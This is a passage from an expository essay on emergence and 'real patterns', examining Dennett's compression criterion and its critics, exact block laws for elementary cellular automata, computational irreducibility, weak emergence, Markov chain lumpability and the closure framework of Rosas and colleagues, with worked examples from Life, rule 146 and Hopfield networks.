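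The entropy of an ensemble can differ greatly from the description length of a state in it. If a fair coin sets every cell of a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, the entropy is 10,000 bits, yet one possible outcome is the empty grid, which can be described in a few words. If the coins are tossed once and a new ensemble is defined in which the grid is certain to be in the resulting state, the entropy is zero, but that state almost certainly takes about 10,000 bits to describe. When a short program can state the probabilities, the average description length of the states is close to the entropy. For example, if the grid contains exactly one glider, equally likely to be in any position and in any of its 16 combinations of shape and direction, the entropy is log₂ 160,000, or about 17.3 bits.

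Abbott's claim therefore requires comparing two ensembles. Even then, a fall in entropy doesn't show that a new level has formed. A deterministic rule can send two states to the same successor but can't send one state to two, so the entropy of the whole grid can fall but never rise. For example, a rule that turns every cell off reduces it to zero in one tick.

The test is too easy to pass when it is applied to single states. A bit map of Rendell's first machine takes 2.72 million bits. A random scatter of the same number of live cells would implement nothing, yet it can be described in about 279,000 bits because live cells are rare. A fairer test would compare the machine with scattered cells of the same density. Jacobus (2026) makes a similar comparison for the Ising model, a grid of up-or-down spins that physicists use to study magnets. Jacobus estimates the description length of single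 grids with ordinary image compressors and compares it with that of sorted and random versions.

### Past records and new data

A zip file of last year's weather readings is shorter than the readings and reproduces them exactly, but nobody can use it to look up tomorrow's weather. By Dennett's stated criterion the readings contain a real pattern. His gamblers need more than that, since they get rich by betting on dots they haven't seen. (A related theory, which Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, examines, identifies the laws of nature with the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data.)

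Compression and prediction are connected, though. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs are shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all *n*-bit strings have a program that saves more than *k* bits. If one chooses the programming language before seeing the tosses, the chance that a run of fair coin tosses allows a saving of more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence that something other than fair coin tosses produced the record, but it does not show that the same process will produce the next one.

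A shorter description does not show what would happen under an intervention. If an experimenter always launches two gliders side by side, recording the left one's path and adding that the right one does the same a fixed distance away saves bits, although neither glider affects the other.

Dennett claims in a footnote that finding a predictive pattern of the sort he describes is finding a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. Changes in what passers-by think the sign means predict the size of the crowd better than changes in the lettering do. That is a good reason to explain the crowd by people's beliefs, but the evidence comes from varying the sign, not from the length of a description.

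### The history of a deterministic automaton

The compression test has a further difficulty in Life, because the low-level description is already far shorter than a complete log. The test run of Rendell's universal machine covered about 160.6 million cells and 115.9 million generations, so a complete log would contain about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ cell values. The rule, the starting pattern and the number of generations determine all of them. The rule takes a few lines, the starting pattern at most 160.6 million bits, and the number of generations 27 bits. A description in terms of tapes and states can't be much shorter than this unless it gives the starting pattern more briefly.

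Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that any system with a simple rule and a simple start has a short description, including the elementary automaton rule 30, whose output looks random. Dennett's noise is similar, because it was pseudo-random and, as he notes, a small subroutine can generate such noise. If frame F were large enough, that subroutine and its starting number would be shorter than the bit map, so even the noise would be a real pattern by his criterion.

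The higher level can still save something in three ways. First, it can shorten the description of the starting pattern. Rendell's machine contains many copies of the same guns and fanouts, so a list of parts and positions is shorter than a bit map. But this saving comes only once, however long the machine runs, and it reflects how Rendell arranged the cells.

Discarding detail shortens the record far more. Someone who cares only about the machine's progress can log 6,113 steps instead of 115.9 million generations and leave out the position of every glider. But useless coarse-grainings also discard detail, so picking out a useful level also requires asking what the remaining information can be used for.

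Lastly, the higher level can save computing time. Anyone who knows that the program doubles a string of ones can predict that three ones will become six without simulating any generations. The enormous savings in Dennett's chess example come from both discarding detail and saving time. Description length doesn't measure time, which is why Wolfram distinguishes having a compressed description from computational reducibility. Computational reducibility requires a short computation that leads from the compressed description to whatever feature of the behaviour one wants to know.

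The physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures time as the number of steps that the shortest program for some data takes to print the data. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just copies it. A state is deep if a short program can reach it only after a very long run.

A defender of Dennett could correctly reply that scientists never have both the rule and the whole starting state. An observer who sees only part of a Life grid and doesn't know the rule can save bits by describing gliders. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman also warns against taking Life as the model for science. Life has a privileged lowest level, and the cells are the only evidence for a glider, whereas real objects show up in several independent kinds of measurement. For example, the last sceptics accepted atoms after quite different methods had given matching values for Avogadro's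 number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance.

### Repairing the test

Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross had already tried to strengthen Dennett's criterion in 2007. In their definition, which Suñé and Martínez set out and criticise, a real pattern must be *projectible*, meaning that one can use it to calculate results for many unobserved cases. This rules out the zip file. Ladyman and Ross judge encodings by logical depth instead of length. They also want to count only patterns needed to fully reconstruct the data, so that several versions of one pattern don't all count as real.

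Suñé and Martínez show that the definition fails to enforce this last requirement. They take three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each, join them into one string A, and write A twice to make a dataset D. A1 is a pattern in D because it occurs twice. Adding 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise to A1 gives a string Q, which is redundant given A1. The definition still counts Q as a pattern, because Q carries information about D and would be excluded only if something shorter than its 400 megabytes could generate all of D, which takes 600.

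In their own version, Q is dispensable for describing D if there is another pattern P such that

$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q).$$

Here *K*(P) is the description length of P, and *K*(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that prints D when given P as an input. P is simpler than Q, and Q adds nothing for someone who already has P, so A1 makes Q dispensable. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for describing that dataset.

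This excludes the padding but admits past records again. If a clerk's file holds two copies of last year's lottery draws, the draws are related to the file as A is to D. They therefore count as a real pattern, though they are useless for predicting next year's draws.

Suñé and Martínez also replace logical depth with description length, which is the more usual measure and agrees with depth in their examples. The two measures disagree in Life. The rule fits into 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's two present values and nine possible counts of live neighbours. A program that has the rule can work out how gliders move, so the law of the glider's motion adds nothing to the rule. Since the rule is probably also the simpler of the two, the law seems dispensable by description length. Yet the law saves a great deal of computing time. Suñé and Martínez say that their definition can use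 logical depth instead, for anyone who prefers it, and that looks like the better choice for Life.

Tyler Millhouse raises a different objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett notes that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, and interprets them as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. Millhouse argues that the practice of data science undermines this reasoning. A simple model might not be a compressed version of the details. For example, an analyst who fits a line to house prices and floor areas gets a short description of the prices. The line is far simpler than any model of bricks and buyers, but nobody could recover those details from it.

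Millhouse's remedy, in *Really Real Patterns* (2021), is to consider how much interpretation a pattern needs. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises the idea, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's example of a spurious pattern is a signal in a dead salmon's brain scan that correlated with taking another person's perspective. Researchers used the scan as a warning to neuroscientists.

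This remedy works well for Rendell's machine. His design fixes in advance which arrangements of gliders count as a 1 on the tape, and the same key works at every step and for other programs. One could also "find" a doubling machine in a grid of meaningless flickering cells, with a table that pairs the grid's state at each tick with the machine's state at each step. But the table would need a new entry for every step, so it would be as long as the run itself.

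## Exact laws for blocks of cells

A table with a new entry for every step can't predict anything. Prediction requires a single key that turns cells into higher-level values at the start, and a higher-level rule that then runs without consulting the cells again. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched the elementary automata for pairs like this. They allowed no errors, so each pair they found amounts to a theorem about the lower-level rule.

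### Two routes to the same row

Suppose an automaton A has the update rule $f_A$, and $P$ is a coarse-graining that gives each block of cells a single value. There are two ways to find the block values at a later time. One is to run A for $T$ ticks and then summarise the result with $P$. The other is to summarise the starting row and apply a higher-level rule $f_B$ to the summary once. Israeli and Goldenfeld require both routes to give the same answer:

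$$P\bigl(f_A^{\,T}(a)\bigr)=f_B\bigl(P(a)\bigr)\quad\text{for every starting row }a.$$

Mathematicians say that summarising and running *commute*. Checking one higher-level step is enough, because the condition covers every starting row, including the row that step ends on. The number of live cells in Life fails the condition, because two patterns with the same count can have different counts one step later.

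Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so after three ticks a block of three cells depends only on the starting states of its own cells and those of the two blocks beside it. To search for exact laws at this block size, Israeli and Goldenfeld run the rule for three ticks on all 512 arrangements of nine cells and record the middle block's final state. Then they pick a map $P$ and look for a contradiction: two arrangements that look the same under $P$ but whose middle blocks end up with different values under $P$. A contradiction rules out the map; if there is none, the recorded outcomes define $f_B$.

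Excluding the two constant maps, there are 254 ways to map blocks of three cells to 0 or 1, 65,534 ways for blocks of four, and over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore also used a second method, which allows more than two values. It starts by merging only two kinds of block, then merges others wherever keeping them separate would cause a contradiction.

### From rule 146 to rule 128

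Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if it is the middle of 111, 100 or 001. Write 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. Here are three ticks of a row whose other cells all start at 0:

```
           cells                    block values
tick 0     010 111 111 111 001      0 1 1 1 0
tick 1     100 011 111 110 110
tick 2     010 101 111 100 000
tick 3     000 000 111 010 000      0 0 1 0 0
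```

The block values have followed rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. To prove that they always do, suppose three neighbouring cells are all 1 after some tick, and call the five cells they depended on *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. Each of *abc*, *bcd* and *cde* must be 111, 100 or 001.

- If *abc* is 100, then *bcd* starts with 00 and must be 001. That makes *cde* either 010 or 011, and neither gives a 1.
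- If *abc* is 001, then *bcd* starts with 01, which already fails.
- If *abc* is 111, then *bcd* starts with 11 and must be 111, and so must *cde*.

So three 1s in a row can only come from five. The same holds for every three neighbouring cells in a longer run, so a run of three or more 1s can only come from a run two cells longer. A block of 111 at tick 3 therefore requires five 1s at tick 2, seven at tick 1 and nine at tick 0, and those nine cells are the block and its two neighbours. Conversely, nine 1s at tick 0 leave at least seven at tick 1, five at tick 2 and three at tick 3. A block is therefore 111 at tick 3 exactly when it and both its neighbours were 111 at tick 0, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

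The argument works only for runs of at least three, because a pair of 1s can also come from 1001. The corresponding map for blocks of two fails because 00 11 00 and 01 11 00 have the same summary, 0 1 0, but after two ticks their middle pairs are 11 and 00 respectively.

Rule 128 also has a formula that gives a block's value after *t* steps without computing the steps in between. The value is 1 only if the 2*t* + 1 values centred on that block were all 1 at the start. A run of 99 blocks with value 1, with a 0 at each end, is therefore gone after 50 steps, or 150 ticks.

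### What the summary throws away

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse-graining can discard. *Irrelevant* detail makes no difference to the long-run behaviour of the cells themselves. In rule 146, for example, the blocks 011110 and 010010 have the same future. After one tick the inner four cells are 0110 in both cases, and the outer two depend on their surroundings in the same way. The blocks 011010 and 010110 also share a future. Merging each pair reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 62 and discards nothing that affects later states.

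*Relevant* detail does affect the cells' future. The map from rule 146 to rule 128 gives both 010 and 011 the value 0, yet replacing one with the other in the starting row can change cells further and further away for as long as the automaton runs. The block law still holds because none of these changes ever alters a block's value. Because the map can discard relevant detail, a rule with random-looking behaviour can have a very simple summary.

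In other cases, people don't care about the discarded detail. Rule 184 is a toy model of one-lane traffic, in which a car moves right whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the road into pairs of cells and record only whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars. These three values follow an exact rule of their own. They correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, the conditions a traffic engineer would want to predict.

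### Which rules have block laws

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), report that they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the rules one gets from these by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both:

| Rule | Its equivalents |
|---|---|
| 30 | 86, 135, 149 |
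| 45 | 75, 89, 101 |
| 106 | 120, 169, 225 |
| 154 | 166, 180, 210 |

They suspected that more computing power would deal with these too. The table for large blocks is enormous, but the original eight-entry rule generates all of it, so it has many regularities that a map can use. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules passed the test, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen automata with the same number of values.

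The later evidence doesn't support their suspicion. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, fill in the map one block at a time and abandon it at the first contradiction. This let them use a laptop to check every map between elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the sixteen rules. They left open whether larger blocks would work.

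### Exact and empty

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 at the first step and stays there. Their map assigns 1 to the block 01010 and 0 to every other five-cell block.

It works because rule 110 never produces 01010. Checking the rule's eight cases shows that 010 can only come from 11100. The block 01010 contains two overlapping copies of 010, with the second starting two cells after the first, so the previous row would need two copies of 11100 the same distance apart. The fourth cell of the first copy would then have to be both 0 and 1. A block like 01010 is called a *Garden of Eden* because it can be part of the starting row but can never appear afterwards.

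The resulting law is exact and holds for every starting row, but it predicts only that something impossible won't happen. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. They exclude maps that give every block the same value, but this map differs from a constant one only in the starting row. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, make a similar complaint about definitions that require only consistency between levels, since merging every state into one satisfies them. Liu and Zhang also require some chosen property of the description to improve, and leave the choice of property to each science.

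Missing blocks also account for most of the 240 successes. Only 30 elementary rules can produce every finite block. The other 226 each have a missing block of some size, so they reduce to rule 0 regardless of their other behaviour. Of the 30, fourteen are simple sums, in which a cell's new value depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain cells are 1, and these have easy block laws. The remaining sixteen are the failures. In each of them, flipping one particular outer neighbour always flips the new value, so one can build a predecessor for any block cell by cell. The missing-block method therefore cannot work on them at any block size.

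So the figure of 240 is weak evidence that useful higher-level laws are common. Israeli and Goldenfeld found better evidence by testing random rules with short descriptions. They allowed only maps that send half of the states to 0 and half to 1, and the success rate still approached 100% as the descriptions got shorter. By contrast, the preprint *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) treats concise higher-level laws as exceptions that depend on favourable symmetries, and argues that no algorithm can find them in general.

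Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for a universal automaton with a more informative summary. They found one in Albert and Culik's 14-value automaton, which has a partly blank rule table. If the blanks are filled in so that a cell keeps its value, pairs of cells have an exact summary in which nothing ever changes. This summary records where three kinds of lasting structure are, but it explains little about what the automaton computes.

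### How much an exact law keeps

Weeks, Polack and Stepney measured the mutual information between automata and their summaries in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*. For an exact law, the mutual information equals the entropy of the summary, because the cells completely determine the block values. If the block values hardly vary, their entropy is low, and an exact law can keep little information about the cells.

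One example groups the cells of rule 162 into pairs. If only the pair 11 counts as 1, the summary follows rule 128 exactly. If any pair containing a 1 counts as 1, the summary roughly follows rule 170, which shifts the row one place to the left. The figures are in bits, for groups of three pairs, averaged over 50 runs.

| | After 4 higher-level steps | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the cells | 4.354 | 4.293 |
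| Information kept by rule 128 (exact) | 0.276 | 0.093 |
| Information kept by rule 170 (approximate) | 1.879 | 1.825 |

The exact law keeps about 6% of the information after four steps and 2% after ten, while the approximate one keeps over 40%. The exact law, rule 128, describes how runs of 1s die out, and in most simulations none were left by the tenth step. The approximate law, rule 170, tracks diagonal streaks that persist. With rule 146, the exact law also describes a pattern that dies out. If coin tosses set the starting row, a block is 111 with probability 1/8 at the start, 1/512 after one step and 1/32,768 after two, while the cells still look as random as they did at the start.

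Weeks and colleagues conclude that a valid coarse-graining is much easier to find than a good one. Mutual information alone can't determine which coarse-graining is good, since keeping every cell would score highest and save no work. But their result explains why people often prefer laws with occasional errors. *Cellular Automata* (2026), a review, describes the usual aim in statistical physics as a coarse rule that holds approximately and may involve chance.

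### Computational irreducibility

The formula for rule 128 skips the intermediate steps. Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million ticks takes about as much work as running it for a million ticks.

This is hard to define because, as *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out, a method could follow steps slightly different from the system's own, so that it wasn't strictly a simulation but still saved no work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, therefore call a system irreducible if any way of computing its *n*th state has to follow roughly the same path as the simulation. They prove that no computation of that state can then be faster than the simulation.

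Showing that a particular automaton is irreducible is a separate problem. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the column of cells below a single starting 1. One is whether the column ever starts to repeat, which would give an obvious shortcut. Another is whether computing the *n*th cell requires "at least O(n) computational effort" (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*), meaning effort that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Even a yes would not show that rule 30 is irreducible, because running it for *n* ticks takes roughly *n*² cell updates, so a faster method could still exist.

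Two papers from September 2026 rule out some shortcuts but leave these questions open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* rules out a column that stays constant, but not one that repeats in a longer cycle. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* shows that a machine with a fixed number of states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of *n*, lowest first, and output the *n*th cell. Such a machine would be very fast, since it would read only 20 digits to find the millionth cell, and the result doesn't exclude a larger one.

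In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability "for lack of a better choice". The two are different. Anyone can compute the state of a Life grid after a million generations, given enough time, but no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it *ever* settles. A universal automaton can still have many starting states whose evolution is easy to predict, such as a single glider.

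### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau bases a theory of emergence on the same idea. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls a higher-level property *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the complete lower-level facts, but only by simulation. He contrasts this with two other kinds of emergence. The bare kind covers any property that a whole can have and its parts can't, such as being a circle. In the strong kind, wholes have causal powers that their parts don't explain, and Bedau sees no evidence that this kind plays any role in science.

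Weak emergence doesn't depend on human limitations. Bedau argues that even a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any person would have to go through every step. His main example is the long-lived R pentomino, and he says the only way to find out whether it ever stops growing is to let it run. People did find out this way, but nobody has proved that there is no other way. The undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for all patterns, but it doesn't rule out a short derivation for this one.

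Oddly, this means weak emergence picks out the facts that exact block laws do not cover. How long a run of 1s will last under rule 146 is not weakly emergent, because there is a formula for it. Bedau allows for higher-level laws about weakly emergent behaviour, but he thinks people learn them by observation. In one variant of Life, a cell turns on or stays on only if it has exactly three live neighbours. Bedau reports that every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few isolated pieces that stay still or blink. In another variant, where the number is two, almost every pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic mass. Both regularities are easy to confirm by experiment, and changing a few starting cells does not disrupt them. But one still has to run the grid to find out which pieces will be left.

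### Does a law have to give a shortcut?

Rendell's universal machine has an exact transition table. Looking up one entry replaces running the whole grid for thousands of generations. This speeds up prediction only by a fixed factor, so predicting a million machine steps still takes a million lookups unless the particular program allows a shortcut. Even with the table, there is no general method for determining whether the machine will ever halt.

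This table gives no general shortcut to long-run behaviour, but it can still be a law. The Life rule gives none either, and it would be strange to deny that it is a law of Life. Rule 0 gives a perfect shortcut, since anyone can instantly predict its state after a billion steps, but it is worthless as a summary of rule 110. So a higher-level law can be informative without giving a shortcut, or the reverse. Rule 128 gives a shortcut for rule 146 and is also modestly informative until the long runs of 1s have gone.

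### Every state or only prepared ones

Rule 128 describes the blocks of rule 146 from any starting row. The machine in Life also satisfies the commuting condition, but only for some states of the grid. For Rendell's first machine, $T$ is 11,040 generations, $f_B$ is the transition table, and $P$ maps the positions of the gliders to the tape and the machine's state. The two routes agree if the grid starts as a properly built machine with room on its stacks, but $P$ is undefined for almost any other grid.

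The difference matters when someone changes the state of the system. If someone flips any cell under rule 146, rule 128 still correctly predicts how the summary of the new row will change, whereas Rendell's table is not guaranteed to remain correct after such a change.

A law that holds only for some states can be better than one that holds for every state. Rule 146 also obeys a law of this kind, which is far more informative than rule 128. Suppose all the 1s start on even-numbered cells. No two 1s are then next to each other, so the arrangements 111, 110 and 011 don't occur. Those are the only three for which rule 146 differs from rule 90, which makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After one tick all the 1s are on odd-numbered cells, and after two they are back on even-numbered cells, so the two rules agree for ever.

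Rule 90 has a shortcut. After 1,024 ticks, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was 1 at the start, and the same holds for every other power of two. Since a million is the sum of seven powers of two, seven such jumps give the exact state of every cell after a million ticks, which rule 128 could never provide. But on a ring of 1,000 cells, rule 146 follows rule 90 from only about one starting row in 2⁴⁹⁹, and a single pair of adjacent 1s is enough to break the law. For example, from 0110, with 0s all around, rule 146 gives 1001 and rule 90 gives 1111.

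## When knowing the parts adds nothing to prediction

The block laws above have no exceptions, because the automata are deterministic and the observer sees every cell. Most systems that people describe at a higher level change partly at random, or seem to, so their laws can only give probabilities. Such a law is still exact if someone who knows the detailed state can't predict the next higher-level state any better than someone who knows only the current higher-level state.

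### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* moves between states at random, and the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. (A cellular automaton is the special case in which every chance is 0 or 1.) Here is a chain with three states:

| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer can't tell A1 from A2 and records both as A. The chain moves to B with chance 0.2 from either, so the records form a chain with two states. From A, the next record is A with chance 0.8 and B with chance 0.2. From B, it is A with chance 0.6 and B with chance 0.4. The original chain stays in A1 for another tick with chance 0.5 and in A2 with chance 0.7, but learning which of the two it is in would not improve any forecast of the records.

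A chain is *strongly lumpable* for a grouping like this one. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition in 1960, and *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) restates it: any two states in the same group must have the same total chance of moving into each group. In symbols, for every group *G* and any two states *x* and *x′* that share a group,

$$\sum_{y\in G}p(y\mid x)=\sum_{y\in G}p(y\mid x').$$

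*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out a theorem that this condition holds exactly when the records form a Markov chain from every possible start. For a deterministic automaton, the condition requires that summarising the state and then running the summary forward give the same result as running the automaton and then summarising.

If A2's row is changed to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, the chance of moving to B is still 0.2 from A1 but is now 0.6 from A2, so no single number is right for A. If the system starts in A1, the chance that B comes next is 0.2. If the system is still in A after one tick, that chance rises to 0.35, and after two ticks in A it rises to about 0.38.

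A long record would not reveal this failure. The altered chain eventually spends 30% of its time in A1, 30% in A2 and 40% in B. Whenever the record then shows A, the two A states are equally likely, whatever came before, so the chance of B next is 0.4, the same as from B. The record therefore looks like tosses of a biased coin, and no statistical test on it could detect the missing information. But someone who could see the underlying state would put the chance of B next at 0.2 or 0.6 whenever the record shows A. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes the same distinction between a rule that works on historical frequencies and one that works from every starting state.

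### Causal states and efficient prediction

Sometimes the latest reading alone predicts the next one poorly, but adding earlier readings fixes this. For example, suppose a lamp's timer has four phases, with the lamp on for two ticks and then off for two. Merging the two "on" phases breaks the lumpability condition, because one leads to "on" and the other to "off". But the last two readings are enough to predict the next one perfectly, since "off, on" is always followed by "on", and "on, on" by "off".

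The physicist Jim Crutchfield's *computational mechanics* deals with such cases by grouping whole histories. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same chances for everything that could follow:

$$p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+L}\mid\text{history})=p(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+L}\mid\text{history}')\quad\text{for every }L.$$

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine) of the process, which is the smallest model that loses no predictive power. The lamp's record has four causal states, one for each pair of successive readings. An observer who has seen only one reading is in an additional, *transient* state and leaves it permanently after the second reading. The record of the altered chain has one causal state, because every history gives the same forecast.

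The entropy of the causal states is the *statistical complexity* of the process, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the minimum information needed to reproduce it. Shalizi, who developed the theory with Crutchfield, used it to make precise his requirement that an emergent level be easier to predict than the one below. What must rise is the efficiency of prediction, which Liu and Zhang write as

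$$\frac{\text{information that the past gives about the future}}{\text{entropy of the causal states}}.$$

For example, suppose two independent switches can flip at each tick, one with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.4. Watching only the slow switch loses almost no predictive information and halves the memory needed for prediction. The table compares this with merging A1 and A2 in the original chain.

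| Process | Bits about the future | Bits of memory | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches | 0.948 | 2 | 0.474 |
| Slow switch only | 0.919 | 1 | 0.919 |
| A1, A2 and B | 0.158 | 1.5 | 0.105 |
| A and B | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.033 |

The slow switch is emergent by Shalizi's definition, but the merged chain is not, even though its law is exact. Merging A1 and A2 removed the difference between them, which was most of what was predictable in the original chain.

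### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different intuition, taken from programming. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. The paper examines when a natural system has a higher level that is self-contained in this way.

The ε-machine of a higher-level process Z groups Z's own histories by what they predict about Z. Rosas and colleagues add a second machine, the *υ-machine* (upsilon-machine), which groups the histories of the detailed process X by what they predict about Z. It keeps only the differences in X that help predict Z. They then define three kinds of closure.

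Z is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does. With *I* for mutual information, this means that for every number of steps *L*,

$$I(\text{past of }Z;\ \text{next }L\text{ values of }Z)=I(\text{past of }X;\ \text{next }L\text{ values of }Z).$$

Z is *causally closed* if the states of its two machines match one to one, so that every lower-level difference that affects Z also shows up in Z's own history. Z is *computationally closed* if merging states of X's ε-machine can produce Z's ε-machine. In that case, a theory of the higher level is a simplified version of the theory of the parts.

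The small examples come out as follows.

| | States in the ε-machine of X | States in the υ-machine of Z | States in the ε-machine of Z | Informationally and causally closed? | Computationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 3 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Altered chain | 3 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |
| Lamp | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |

Informational and causal closure share a column because they are equivalent, which is Rosas and colleagues' first theorem. If the ε-machine and the υ-machine match, they predict equally well. In the other direction, Z's causal states also group the histories of X, because Z is a function of X. If that grouping loses no predictive power, it can't merge any histories that the υ-machine keeps apart. It also can't separate any that the υ-machine merges, because an ε-machine never has more states than prediction requires.

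Their second theorem covers higher levels that depend only on the current state of X, as in all three examples. For these, informational closure implies computational closure. The causal states of X contain everything that its past reveals about its future, and so everything that its past reveals about the future of Z. The υ-machine therefore only merges causal states of X and never splits one. If Z is closed, its ε-machine is the υ-machine and must be a merged version too. (The theorem fails for levels that involve the past. A level that reports what the state was one tick ago can be informationally closed without being computationally closed.)

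The altered chain shows that the converse is false. Its record has a one-state machine, and merging all the states of any machine produces a one-state machine. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample with four underlying states, in which the record looks like fair coin tosses, but anyone who knows the current state can predict the next toss with certainty. So computational closure by itself is a poor reason to call something a law. Most groupings are not even computationally closed. In another of their examples, the detailed process has two causal states, but merging the wrong pair of values gives a record with infinitely many causal states, because every further tick without a change alters the forecast.

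The third theorem applies lumpability to the causal states of X instead of its raw states. Under mild conditions, informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the causal states. Computational closure corresponds only to *weak* lumpability, which means that the merged process is a Markov chain from at least one starting distribution. The altered chain is weakly lumpable, since its coin-toss law holds as long as A1 and A2 start out equally likely. Starting the system in A1 breaks that law, whereas the original chain's law holds from every starting state. The theorem is also useful in practice because algorithms that search for lumpable groupings already exist. For large systems, the hard part is estimating the causal states from data.

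### A gas and a memory network

Rosas and colleagues test the framework on several standard models. The simplest is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each tick, one of *n* molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in which chamber. With 40 molecules, about 848 million arrangements put exactly 30 on the left, and all of them give the same odds for the next count. The count is therefore strongly lumpable, and closed in all three senses. A simulation can track 41 possible counts instead of about a trillion arrangements without losing accuracy.

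The second example is a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which *n* neurons are each either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. If $p^\mu_i$ is the value of neuron *i* in pattern μ, the connection between neurons *i* and *j* has strength $\frac1n\sum_\mu p^\mu_i p^\mu_j$. Starting from a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network tends to settle into the complete one. Rosas and colleagues describe its state by its overlap with each pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and near 0 for an unrelated state:

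$$Z^\mu=\frac1n\sum_i p^\mu_i X_i.$$

Substituting the connection strengths into the total input to neuron *j* gives $\sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu$. Each neuron's chance of being on at the next tick therefore depends on the current state only through the overlaps. This means the overlaps are closed, and you can predict which memory the network will retrieve from these few numbers as well as you could from the state of every neuron. The result is exact because the formula for the connection strengths also connects each neuron to itself. Many versions of the model omit these self-connections, which makes a neuron's input also depend slightly on its own state.

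In both models, the higher-level law follows from the lower-level rule in a few lines, so closure doesn't make a law underivable in Abbott's sense. Closure means that once the law has been derived, nobody has to go back to the molecules or neurons. Closure also doesn't imply that software-like levels could run on anything, because, as Rosas and colleagues point out, the lower level's own dynamics determine which higher-level processes it can support.

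### Closed levels with nothing in them

Some worthless levels pass the closure test perfectly. If one part of a system is pure noise, neither its own past nor the other parts help predict it, so it is informationally closed. A constant, such as a map that assigns the number 1 to every state, is also closed.

Rosas and colleagues respond by ranking levels according to their ε-machines instead of treating every closed level as a discovery. Noise and constants both have a single-state ε-machine, so both are at the trivial end of the ranking. The empty law for rule 110, under which every block has the value 0 after the first step, belongs there too. If a system contains two exact copies of the same process, the copies share a place in the ranking and count as one level.

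The ranking can separate quantities that look equally uninteresting, such as the parity of the number of 1s (whether it is odd or even) under two elementary automaton rules on a ring. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. Each cell contributes to three new values, so the parity never changes. Under rule 60, a cell becomes 1 if either it or its left neighbour, but not both, is 1. Each cell contributes to two new values, so the number of 1s is even from the first tick onwards. Parity is therefore constant after the first tick under both rules, but under rule 150 it stores one bit about the starting row and has a two-state machine, while under rule 60 it stores nothing.

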